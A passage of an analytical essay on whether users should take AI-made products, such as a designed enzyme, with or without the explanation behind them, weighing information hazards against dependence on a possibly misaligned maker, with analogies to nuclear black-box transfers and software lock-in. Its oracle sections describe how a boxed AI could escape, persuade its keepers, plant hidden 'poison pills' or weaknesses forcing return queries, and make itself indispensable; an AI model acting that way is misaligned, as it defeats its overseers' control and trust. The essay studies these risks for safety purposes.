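# Dependence on an AI system created by deliverables without explanations

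## What an unexplained deliverable is, and the choice it creates

People who want a program, a molecule, a design or a proof from an AI system can ask for the product alone or for the product and the knowledge behind it. The product is the *deliverable*, and the AI system that produced it is its *maker*. An *unexplained deliverable* comes without the reasoning, methods or documentation that people would need to change it. An *explained deliverable* comes with enough explanation for people to repair and adapt it themselves. The choice between them is hardest when the maker is very capable, people do not fully trust it, and someone could use the knowledge behind the product to do harm.

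Suppose the operators of a water-treatment plant ask an AI to design an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, to break down a pollutant. The AI's method for designing such enzymes would also help someone design toxins, so the operators ask only for the sequence, the string of perhaps a few hundred amino acids from which a laboratory can make the protein. The enzyme works. A year later, a factory upstream switches to a related chemical that the enzyme doesn't break down. Only the AI can work out which amino acids to change, so the operators ask it again.

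The story is invented, but pollutants do change like this. PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in nonstick coatings and firefighting foams, are a family of more than 14,000 synthetic compounds with very strong carbon–fluorine bonds. When regulators put pressure on one of them, PFOA, manufacturers turned to substitutes, mainly one with the trade name GenX, which has a shorter carbon chain and a different linkage in the middle (*Convergent GenX biodegradation by genomically designed and functionally screened synthetic bacterial consortia*). An enzyme for PFOA might well fail on GenX. According to *Distinguishing PFAS biotransformation from defluorination and destruction*, nobody can assume that an enzyme active on one model fluorinated compound will work on PFAS with other structures.

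There are also AI systems that design enzymes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find enzymes that break down polyurethane under industrial conditions where known enzymes perform poorly (*Glycolysis-compatible urethanases for polyurethane recycling*). The generative model RFdiffusion2 goes further by producing the backbone of a new enzyme from a simple description of the reaction. The Institute for Protein Design's *Introducing RFdiffusion2* mentions plastic degradation as a use.

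General-purpose models can now run much of a protein-design project on their own. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets and succeeded against 14, with no scientific guidance after the opening prompt, though binding is a simpler task than catalysing a reaction. On one target, a protein involved in inflammation, one Claude model succeeded where a generally more capable one failed, and the company is not sure why. So people can have a molecule that works without a good explanation of what made the difference.

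Claude used design tools in that experiment that anyone can use, and Anthropic published its prompts and data, so other protein engineers could continue from where Claude stopped. They couldn't do this in the enzyme story, because nobody but the maker has the method.

### Working is not the same as changeable

The users in the story can measure how fast their enzyme breaks down the pollutant, check what the by-products are, and run it for months at different temperatures. They can learn from these tests whether the enzyme works, but rather little about how to make it work on something else. A deliverable can therefore pass every test and still be unexplained, and the gap shows only when the first *revision* is needed, meaning a repair, update or adaptation after the handover.

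If the users cannot make the revision themselves, they need another *query*, which is one request to the maker together with its answer. They would not need one if they had the maker's *know-how*, which is general knowledge of how to make things of a certain kind. People can reuse know-how for purposes nobody requested. A person who knows how to design an enzyme for one pollutant can probably design one for another, and this generality makes know-how both valuable and a cause for concern.

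Explanations also vary in how much they reveal. Notes on which parts of this enzyme tolerate changes would help people make small revisions but would give a designer of toxins very little help. A full account of the design method would help both groups. Whether an explanation can help people revise a product without also helping others cause harm depends partly on the product, and will differ between an enzyme and a payroll program.

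### The oracle: an AI that only answers questions

The closest existing theory concerns AI that people confine to answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed what they call an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only through its answers. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, also use the term for a component that a larger system queries for one specialised job, such as solving equations. The maker in the enzyme story is a general, very capable oracle that its users happen to consult about proteins.

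An oracle is appealing because it can affect the world only through the person who reads its answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, adds a political attraction. Groups with opposed values would each want a different autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

The system may be *misaligned*, which means that it pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it works for. An AI that proposes a useless enzyme because it misjudged the chemistry has made a mistake, but that doesn't make it misaligned. A misaligned AI might design an enzyme that works well but build in a weakness so that the users have to return, or it might use the exchange to gain more access than they meant to give it. It doesn't have to be malicious to do this. It only needs an aim that the users don't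 share and wouldn't approve of.

Confining an AI does not remove this danger. The companion paper lists several ways a boxed AI could still get what it wants. It could persuade its keepers to release it, hand over brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills", or become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. Sarma and Hay add that hard-to-verify answers could serve plans the user knows nothing about.

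Dependence is the item on that list most relevant to the enzyme. The oracle literature, which is mainly about confinement, treats it as one hazard among many. The idea that unexplained deliverables create dependence is a further inference that goes beyond those papers. If a society runs on thousands of products that only one AI can repair, that AI has become very important to it, and this can happen without anyone being tricked.

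The companion paper discusses a standard precaution, which is to limit what the oracle can output, in the extreme case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each extra possible answer gives a manipulator more room to work in. But the paper also notes that fuller answers may make up for this, since people then need fewer follow-up questions. Explanations involve a similar tradeoff. A long explanation gives a misaligned maker more room to manipulate users in a single answer, but users may then need far fewer answers later.

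### How a true answer can do harm

Asking for the explanation can end badly even if the maker is entirely honest, wants what its users want, and is correct in everything it tells them about enzyme design.

Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He deliberately excludes false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. In the enzyme story, accuracy adds to the danger because a correct explanation of the design method would help a poisoner as well as the plant, and a wrong one would be useless to both.

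Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough. His example of an idea hazard is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom doesn't apply this distinction to AI deliverables, but it suggests why people might accept the enzyme's sequence and refuse an explanation of the method behind it. The sequence is data about one harmless protein, whereas anyone who learns the general method can apply it elsewhere.

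The harm can also occur when nobody involved has bad intentions at the time the users ask. Bostrom also describes development hazards, in which progress in some field gives people new capabilities and the bad consequences follow later. For example, physicists who had entered their profession for the joy of discovery found themselves complicit in the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the enzyme case, this could happen in a very ordinary way. An engineer at the plant writes up the method, colleagues pass it on, and some years later it reaches someone who wants to use it for harm.

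A method for designing useful molecules can also design poisonous ones. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a generative model for drug discovery that was set up to avoid toxic molecules. Its users reversed that one objective, and within hours the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic compounds. People who build protein-design tools give similar warnings about their own work. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026), which presents a search method with uses in enzyme design, acknowledges in its broader impact statement that others could apply such methods to proteins with toxic effects. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) cautions that a user could simply ask its protein-design agent for toxins.

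Helpful research can also involve toxic substances. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this example to show why it is often difficult to tell helpful biology from harmful biology.

How much harm the know-how would do is less certain. A poisoner with a design method still has to make what they design, and the evidence that Chan and colleagues review suggests that this is difficult. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. But on biosecurity tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to another analysis cited in the review, the laboratory obstacle is overstated. Enzyme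 design is done on a computer, where AI seems to help most, but a design method alone would not be enough to produce a weapon.

AI companies already act on the worry, mostly by restricting who may ask. In August 2026 Anthropic was diverting requests about molecular design from its Fable 5 model to a less capable one. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company offers that newer model, its strongest for life-science research, only to vetted organisations. Such rules don't settle what a vetted user should receive, and the operators of a treatment plant would presumably pass the vetting.

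### The two risks, and what people disagree about

The *hazard avoided* is how much people reduce the chance of catastrophe by keeping the know-how from spreading. *Exposure* is the chance of catastrophe that comes from querying a possibly misaligned maker. Users who take the sequence alone avoid the hazard but add exposure, because they have to query the maker for every revision they could otherwise have made themselves. Withholding the explanation is worthwhile if the hazard avoided is larger than the added exposure. Both are chances of catastrophe, so in principle people can compare them directly. In practice nobody has a good number for either, and Bostrom expressly declines to estimate how common or serious information hazards are.

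The choice is easy in the extreme cases. If people knew that the AI was on their side, asking it further questions would add no risk, and they could keep dangerous methods secret with only some inconvenience. If they knew that it was misaligned, they should not have asked it for the enzyme at all. If the method is harmless, such as one for laying out a spreadsheet, they may as well have the explanation. The choice is hard when the AI is probably aligned and knowledge of the method is probably dangerous, which may be true of much useful AI work in chemistry and biology.

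People in that region have three options. They can ask for the product alone and return to the maker whenever it needs a revision, much as some nuclear suppliers provide working equipment but hide how it works from the user. They can also ask for the explanation, accept that some know-how will spread, and make later revisions themselves. Or they can take the product alone and refuse to return to the maker. They would then maintain it through their own experiments or with weaker tools they trust more, or replace it when it fails.

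Which course is best depends on four questions of fact:

- How often do revisions come? An enzyme that works unaltered for thirty years costs no further queries. If the pollutant changes every spring, the users are back every spring.
- How does exposure add up over many queries? Each might bring a fresh and roughly equal danger, which a short formula can then accumulate. Or most of the danger might lie in the first, since a maker that means harm could already have done it there.
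- Can people take over a product they did not make? Skilled engineers might work out an unexplained enzyme by trial and error. They might also receive a full explanation and still be unable to use it.
- Does withholding the explanation actually keep the know-how from spreading? A sequence may give away a good deal to an expert who studies it, and Bostrom points out that the mere demonstration that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

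## The case for asking for the product without the explanation

The operators of the treatment plant can take only the enzyme's sequence now and ask for the design method later if they need it. But if they take the method now and later learn that someone is using it to make toxins, they can do little about it, because nobody can make people forget what they have read. Users rarely know in advance how dangerous a piece of know-how is, so they have a good reason to begin with the product alone.

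They also have a reason that concerns the maker, since a short answer leaves a misaligned AI less room to manipulate them.

### Nobody can take know-how back

American nuclear law treats equipment and knowledge differently. Before US companies can sell a reactor abroad, the government has to conclude a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, with the buyer's country. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) lists the conditions that country has to accept. The US can demand its nuclear material and equipment back if the country ends international inspections or sets off a nuclear explosive. For secret technical data, the list includes only a promise not to pass the data to another country without US consent. Shipping a reactor back would be extremely hard, but a government could at least ask for it, whereas it would make no sense to ask for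 the return of what an engineer has learned.

Promises about how people will use their knowledge don't solve this, since people can withdraw them. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. Nephew points out that the country still has a sovereign right to leave the agreement and start. It would then have to acquire the technology, but if it had learned how to enrich uranium before making the promise, it could begin right away. A confidentiality agreement at the treatment plant would have the same weakness, because engineers who signed it in good faith would still know the method after they changed jobs.

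Know-how also serves many more purposes than a product, which makes its dangers harder to judge. The users can get a fair idea of the harm an enzyme could do by studying one protein. To estimate the harm from the method, they would have to guess what every future reader might want to make with it. Users who start to worry about the maker can stop querying it, but once a method has spread, strangers can use it for as long as copies exist.

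One objection is that somebody else will discover the method anyway. The United States learned this after the Second World War. Nephew describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned the transfer of all nuclear material, equipment and technology to other countries. The government even restricted what it told Britain, a key participant in the wartime bomb project. By 1953 both Britain and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower then reversed the policy with his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses.

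So total secrecy lasted about seven years and did not stop the countries that most wanted the bomb. A defender of secrecy about the enzyme method could reply that seven years is worth having if people use the time to prepare. They could also say that Britain and the Soviet Union were major powers, whereas the worry with the enzyme method is that it will reach a small group that could never have worked it out alone. I think both replies are fair, but they get weaker as more AI systems can produce the same method on request.

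### A short answer gives a misaligned maker less to work with

An explanation is a long piece of writing meant to change what its readers believe and do, which makes it a very good way for a misaligned AI to influence them. A product delivered alone, such as a string of amino acids, can't be used to flatter, reassure or persuade them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this intuition into a design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises a reward (a score its designers give it), and gets the highest possible reward by escaping. They also assume that at least one possible output, which they label *e*, would eventually lead people to release the oracle. Under these assumptions, an oracle that is free to output anything will output *e*.

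Their remedy is to restrict the oracle to a list of permitted answers, *L*, that excludes *e*. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but no answer on the list lets it, so its best option is the permitted answer that earns the most reward. For general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

The users also need a way to score the answer. Suppose that *L* is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The users read the answer, wait a week and rank the companies. If the company that the oracle chose comes in at rank *r*, and |*L*| is the number of companies on the list, the reward is

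(|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. Some questions have no such ranking. If users ask which of several research projects to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice along with another that they pick at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

The design is safe only under certain conditions. One condition that matters a great deal for unexplained deliverables is that the oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cares about later rewards might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. It would also have a motive to build in a weakness that brings users back. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss this motive, but their condition would rule it out. It is uncertain whether any real AI system meets the condition, and users can't find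 out by reading the answers.

The other condition is that users must be able to check each answer before they ask for the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This works if they can verify the first half by itself. If they can verify only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, even if each half is safe on its own.

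Revisions can easily create this situation. The enzyme that the operators use next year will combine the maker's original answer with its later changes. Their tests can show that the original enzyme breaks down the pollutant, but can't rule out a hidden weakness that a later change could exploit. The design requires the operators to verify all of the first answer before asking for the second, and they have verified only part of it.

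Another problem is that an enzyme is not a very short answer. Each position in the sequence can hold any of twenty amino acids, so a sequence of 300 can carry about 1,300 bits, far more than the five in the example. But those bits go to a laboratory that makes the protein, and nobody has to read them as an argument. Taking the sequence alone therefore protects the operators fairly well against persuasion but hardly at all against sabotage. A large computer program would protect them less against persuasion, since its comments and the names of its parts can also contain messages to a reader.

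The operators could come closer to the real design if they prepared the list themselves. They might use ordinary protein-design software to generate 32 candidate enzymes, replace any that look hazardous, and ask the powerful AI only which one is most likely to work. That answer carries five bits of information. They could then test the AI's choice against a random candidate from the list, as in the research-funding example. This would be much safer than accepting a sequence the AI invented, but the result could be no better than the best candidate on the list. People turn to a very capable AI mostly because their own tools can't produce a good candidate, so they would lose much of the benefit of using it.

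The paper supports its list-based design with argument but no experiment. Its one experiment tests the other design, an oracle that is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, and uses a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. The list-based design supports short answers that people can check, which include some unexplained deliverables but leave out many others.

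### Selling a machine and hiding how it works

Nuclear exporters face a similar choice about what to hand over. In a *black-box transfer*, a supplier provides working equipment but hides how it works from the user. In *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (July 2026), Nephew compares this to an electric guitarist playing behind a curtain. The audience sees the amplifier and hears the music but can't see the player's hands.

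Nephew's 2020 report recommended the practice for nuclear reactors. At the time, the United States was pressing its partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing permanently, and many refused. Russia and China asked for less, offered generous loans and won contracts. Nephew proposed black-box reactors, among other measures, to make American terms easier to accept without making weapons easier to build.

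He reasoned that new designs might soon let a country run a reactor without local experts. If few local technicians work on the core technology, fewer people learn things that would help a weapons programme, so the supplier can ask for less access for its inspectors. Another advantage of new designs is that their inner workings may be commercial secrets, whereas many existing designs are public. The supplier might also take back the spent fuel, which would remove another source of weapons material.

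Nephew acknowledged that a country might "peek inside" the box, or break it open after a falling-out, so he advised the United States to choose partners based on their technical level and record on weapons. He also noted that some countries want the knowledge for their own scientists, or would find a sealed machine patronising. Saudi Arabia seemed less likely to mind. An official at its nuclear authority told him in 2016 that the country had only 40 to 50 people in nuclear science, most of them working with radioactive sources for civilian uses.

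By July 2026 Nephew had made the bargain more explicit. He argued that if Saudi Arabia decided against enrichment, the United States could accept the existing level of inspections and black-box everything it supplied, down to the reactor components. The Saudis would give up knowledge of the facilities in exchange for lighter inspections. If they insisted on enrichment, they would have to accept both the black box and stronger inspections.

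He treats the two cases differently because reactors and centrifuges carry different risks. A country with a black-box reactor would still have to build other facilities to extract material for a bomb. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it very fast, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel, which needs less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium, which has about 90 percent. A country with a black-box centrifuge plant could therefore switch it to making weapons material at once, without understanding how the centrifuges work.

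The same problem could arise with AI. Withholding know-how helps only when the know-how is the dangerous part. If a finished molecule or program can itself do great harm, hiding the method doesn't remove the main danger, because users still have the product.

### The US–Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia have signed an agreement that could lead to a black-box enrichment plant. The American energy secretary signed it on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister signed it two days later (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). Many people in Washington are wary of it because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would quickly follow.

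The agreement does not itself provide for an enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the deal, read the documents that the administration sent to Congress. Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments will begin a two-year joint study of enrichment, and Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium under the agreement only if both consent in writing afterward. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium up to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after another study. The higher limit worries the Association because enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

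According to press reports, if the study favours enrichment, the United States might build and run the plant itself so that Saudi staff would have no direct access to the centrifuges. The published text doesn't explain how such a plant would work, but the details may be in two confidential side letters. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

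Nephew became more favourable to the deal once he had seen the text. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (September 2026), he notes that the deal forbids the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes information on producing weapons-usable material. Americans therefore could not legally tell the Saudis how enrichment works, and any enrichment plant would have to be a black box. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, agrees that the text does not oblige the United States to supply sensitive technology, but adds that a deal which explicitly opens a path to enrichment will do little to reassure critics.

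On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Three Republicans sided with the Democrats, and one Democrat was absent after a stroke. The sponsors plan to return to the issue when their party takes control of Congress. The 30-year agreement takes effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026).

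Even then, the United States might not carry it out. President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition, but White House officials still insist on it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Since the study takes two years, the governments are unlikely to decide on a plant before the end of 2028.

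The agreement is therefore a precedent for the reasoning behind black boxes, but it is not yet evidence of how well they work. The Arms Control Association says the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, in a black box or otherwise.

### How a black box can leak

The Arms Control Association doubts that the plant's technology would stay secret, even if no Saudi employee ever entered the plant. Information could leak during the joint study, when experts from both countries will discuss which technologies might suit the kingdom. The Saudi nuclear regulator might require details of the plant before allowing it to operate. Saudi Arabia would also need information about the plant to make its required declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

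These leaks would come from ordinary, legitimate work, and the method behind the enzyme could leak in the same way. The more a product affects public safety, the harder it is to keep unexplained. A water regulator, for example, would want to know what the enzyme's by-products are and why it won't harm fish before letting anyone release it near a river. The operators could answer some of these questions with tests, but they would have to ask the maker about others, and the maker's answers might reveal much of the method.

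The Association also worries that Saudi Arabia could seize or nationalise the plant if relations broke down, and that war or unrest could endanger it. Users of an AI's product already have it, so they could try to work out how it was made without seizing anything.

Nephew wrote in July that black-boxing is "not foolproof", though he did not answer the Association by name. For an enrichment plant, he would add inspections and make suitable technical data public. He still sees considerable merit in black-boxing, because a country that is sure of its fuel supply has less reason to develop enrichment itself.

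Their disagreement is largely about what would happen without the black box. If Saudi Arabia would otherwise build its own centrifuges or buy them elsewhere, an American box could well be an improvement, even a leaky one. Zengerle reports that senators who supported the deal argued that Riyadh would turn to China. The Arms Control Association is sceptical. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far, and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. If the alternative is no enrichment in Saudi Arabia at all, the box adds an avoidable risk. An expert at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants the study to conclude that Saudi Arabia can import fuel services, as many other countries do.

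People who defend unexplained deliverables should also say what alternative they are comparing them with. Taking only the enzyme has an advantage over publishing the design method, because it keeps a dangerous method out of circulation, even if parts of it leak. But it looks considerably worse than cleaning the water with an older process that needs no AI.

### Who keeps the knowledge

In nuclear trade, the trusted party keeps the knowledge. The United States understands its own centrifuges and worries about what the customer might do with them, so it would supply the output and keep the method. When operators ask an AI for an enzyme without an explanation, they withhold the method from possible poisoners by also withholding it from themselves, so only the AI, the party under suspicion, knows how to change it.

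This makes repairs much more dangerous. When a centrifuge breaks down in an American-run plant, the technicians who go in to fix it work for the government that built the box to protect its own secrets, and that government can tell from their reports whether they did the job properly. When the enzyme stops working, the operators have to call in the system they are worried about, and none of their own people can tell whether the new sequence contains a repair or a trap.

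The Saudi government's situation is closer to the operators'. It would host a plant that it could not repair or modify, and would depend on a supplier whose aims might one day differ from its own. Nephew and the Arms Control Association mostly consider the box from the American side, where the main question is whether the technology stays secret. A customer has to consider what the supplier could do with the control that this secrecy gives it, which is one of the main reasons to want the explanation.

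People could recreate the nuclear arrangement by giving the explanation to a small group they trust, such as a national laboratory, which would make the revisions and keep the method from everyone else. But somebody would first have to ask the AI for the explanation and rely on its answer, so the users would be accepting some of the risk they hoped to avoid by taking the product alone.

Nephew would let a country that knows less about its reactors accept lighter inspection, because it is less able to build a bomb. That bargain also changes when the supplier is the suspect, because operators who know less are less able to detect wrongdoing by the supplier. If they take only the sequence, they need to test the enzyme more thoroughly than operators who also received the method, and repeat the tests after every revision.

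## The case for asking for the explanation as well

With the explanation, the operators could make at least some revisions to the enzyme themselves. The main reason to ask for it is that they could then stop using the maker if they came to distrust it.

Much of the case comes from software engineering and economics. Programmers have long known that a program becomes hard to change once the people who wrote it have gone, and economists have studied what suppliers do to customers who can't leave. Most of these writers had human suppliers in mind, and not all of their arguments apply to an AI that may be misaligned.

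### What programmers know besides the code

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce an understanding in their own heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. He called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

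A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can say which part of the code deals with which part of the company's affairs, and why each part is the way it is. If the company introduces a new kind of bonus, the programmer can also see the best way to add it, perhaps because it works much like overtime, which the program already handles. Naur thought that nobody could fully write down this last ability, because it depends on noticing that two things in the world are alike. He compared it to recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine, which people do without being able to state the rules.

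His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. One group of programmers had written a compiler that worked very well. Another group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the original programmers. Even so, in several major proposals they ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and suggested patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without such advice. After about ten years of changes, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

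Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew. The groups that ran it at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers could easily solve. Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but they show that it can happen even when the documentation is good and the readers are motivated.

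On Naur's account, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results. People notice the death when they need a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, though he added that new programmers would nearly always have some other knowledge to start from. He usually advised throwing away the old code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

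By this standard, an enzyme delivered without an explanation is dead from the day the plant receives it, because nobody there has ever understood how it works or why it was designed that way.

Naur's argument is also a problem for people who want the explanation, because it suggests that a written one won't be enough. He thought new programmers had to learn by working closely with the existing ones, much as people learn a musical instrument from a teacher. Likewise, the operators would have to propose changes to the enzyme, hear what the maker thinks of them and try again, perhaps dozens of times, and each exchange is a query. An explanation good enough to free them from the maker later could therefore require a lot of exposure to it at the start.

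The computer scientists Barn and Clark are more hopeful about writing things down. They point out that a program may have several theories, and argue that people must be able to state these separately from the program. Otherwise, the program would be the only way to show that a theory meets the requirements, and that test would come too late in the project. If they are right, a document could give operators much of what they need. Experiments on how well people actually do with code and documents are covered later.

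People can also lose the theory of a program while they are still building it. Willison (2026), in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, quotes the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but the bigger problem was that no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey calls this "cognitive debt". Willison, a programmer, had a similar experience when he asked an AI for whole features and didn't review how it had built them. The features worked surprisingly well, but each one made the next harder to think about, and he got lost in his own projects.

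### Sixty years of the Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system more than 60 years old. Its programmers wrote it in COBOL, an early business programming language, and in assembly, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Virtually every other IRS system depends on its output, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025).

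The IRS has tried to replace the file at least twice. The first replacement was supposed to cost $66 million and start work in 2001, according to *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). After delays and cost overruns, the IRS gave up on it in 2009. By then the agency had spent about $3.7 billion on the modernisation programme that included it.

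The second attempt began the same year. By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on it and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. GAO notes that one key milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023. In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes, including this one, to reconsider its priorities. It later drafted a list of nine new initiatives to pursue instead.

Lost understanding explains only part of the $2 billion cost. The IRS also faced budget cuts, concerns about a contractor's work, and repeated changes in its leaders' priorities. An earlier GAO audit, *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*, found that the agency had suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to other work.

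But a shortage of people who understand old systems does make them harder to maintain or replace. In 2018 GAO found that several old IRS systems were at risk partly because the agency lacked staff with critical skills. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists 11 federal systems as most in need of replacement. The two Treasury systems on the list are 59 and 51 years old. They use COBOL and assembly, and fewer and fewer people can support them.

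The Master File is also a reason to doubt Naur's advice to start afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program. He may be right about a program that stands alone, but this is much less likely when hundreds of other programs rely on the old one's exact behaviour, including behaviour that nobody remembers choosing. A single enzyme in a treatment tank is far easier to replace than the Master File, but an enzyme that many plants have built their processes around might not be.

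The IRS at least owns its code and employs people who can change it. A capable AI could probably help them work out what the old code does. But if they asked the AI only for a working replacement, they might end up with a system that nobody understands, when at least a few people understand the current one.

### What it costs to leave a supplier

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a *switching cost*. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that customers face one whenever they have made an investment specific to their current seller that they would have to repeat with a new one. Switching costs often arise with repairs, refills and other follow-on purchases. High enough switching costs produce *lock-in*, in which the customer stays even on bad terms.

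Suppose an ordinary company designed the plant's enzyme, and each revision costs it $10,000 to make. A rival could make revisions for the same amount and would charge no more than that, but it would first need $200,000 from the plant to work out how the enzyme behaves. The plant expects to need five revisions.

If the plant switches, it pays $200,000 plus five times $10,000, or $250,000 in all. So the first company can charge up to $50,000 for each revision, five times what it costs, before the plant would do better to leave. If *c* is the cost of a revision, *S* the switching cost and *n* the number of revisions still to come, the highest price the company can charge is

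*p* = *c* + *S* / *n*

Suppose the plant also has an explanation of the enzyme, and a rival who reads it needs only $50,000 to get started. The most the first company can charge per revision then falls to $20,000, which saves the plant up to $150,000 over five revisions. The plant saves this money even if it never hires the rival or makes a revision itself, because the first company knows the plant could do either.

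A company that foresaw this would charge more for the explanation, or sell the enzyme cheaply without one. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) calls the second strategy "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. If several companies compete for the plant's first order, each knows that the winner can later collect an extra $200,000 on revisions, so competition could push the price of the original enzyme as much as $200,000 below cost. In the simplest economic models, the price falls by that full amount, and the plant pays no more in total than it would have without lock-in.

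Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse than this, because high prices for follow-on purchases distort what customers buy. A revision might be worth $30,000 to the plant and cost $10,000 to make. Both sides could gain from a sale, but at a price of $50,000 the plant won't buy the revision and will keep using an enzyme poorly suited to its water. Klemperer's everyday example is a cheap printer with expensive ink, whose owner prints too little. He also says there is little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, although the limited laboratory evidence suggests they do.

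In the related *hold-up problem*, a supplier demands better terms after the customer has made an investment that only pays off if they keep dealing with each other. Farrell and Klemperer quote the economist Oliver Williamson, who described a "fundamental transformation" in such relationships. Many companies can compete on equal terms for the plant's first order, but the winner then has an advantage over the others because it controls something specific to the deal, in this case the knowledge of how to change the enzyme.

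Sometimes the parties can accept that hold-up will occur, and the supplier can compensate the customer in advance, for example with a discount on the first order. This may work when the supplier wants money. It won't work for users who worry about exposure, because no discount on the first enzyme would make up for a catastrophe that came with the fifth.

Suppliers can also raise switching costs on purpose. According to Klemperer, Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other companies couldn't sell blades for them, and Kodak tried to stop independent firms from repairing its photocopiers. An AI could similarly choose, from several enzymes that work equally well, the one that is hardest for others to modify. The operators couldn't tell from the sequence that it had done so.

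### Depending on the system that makes the software

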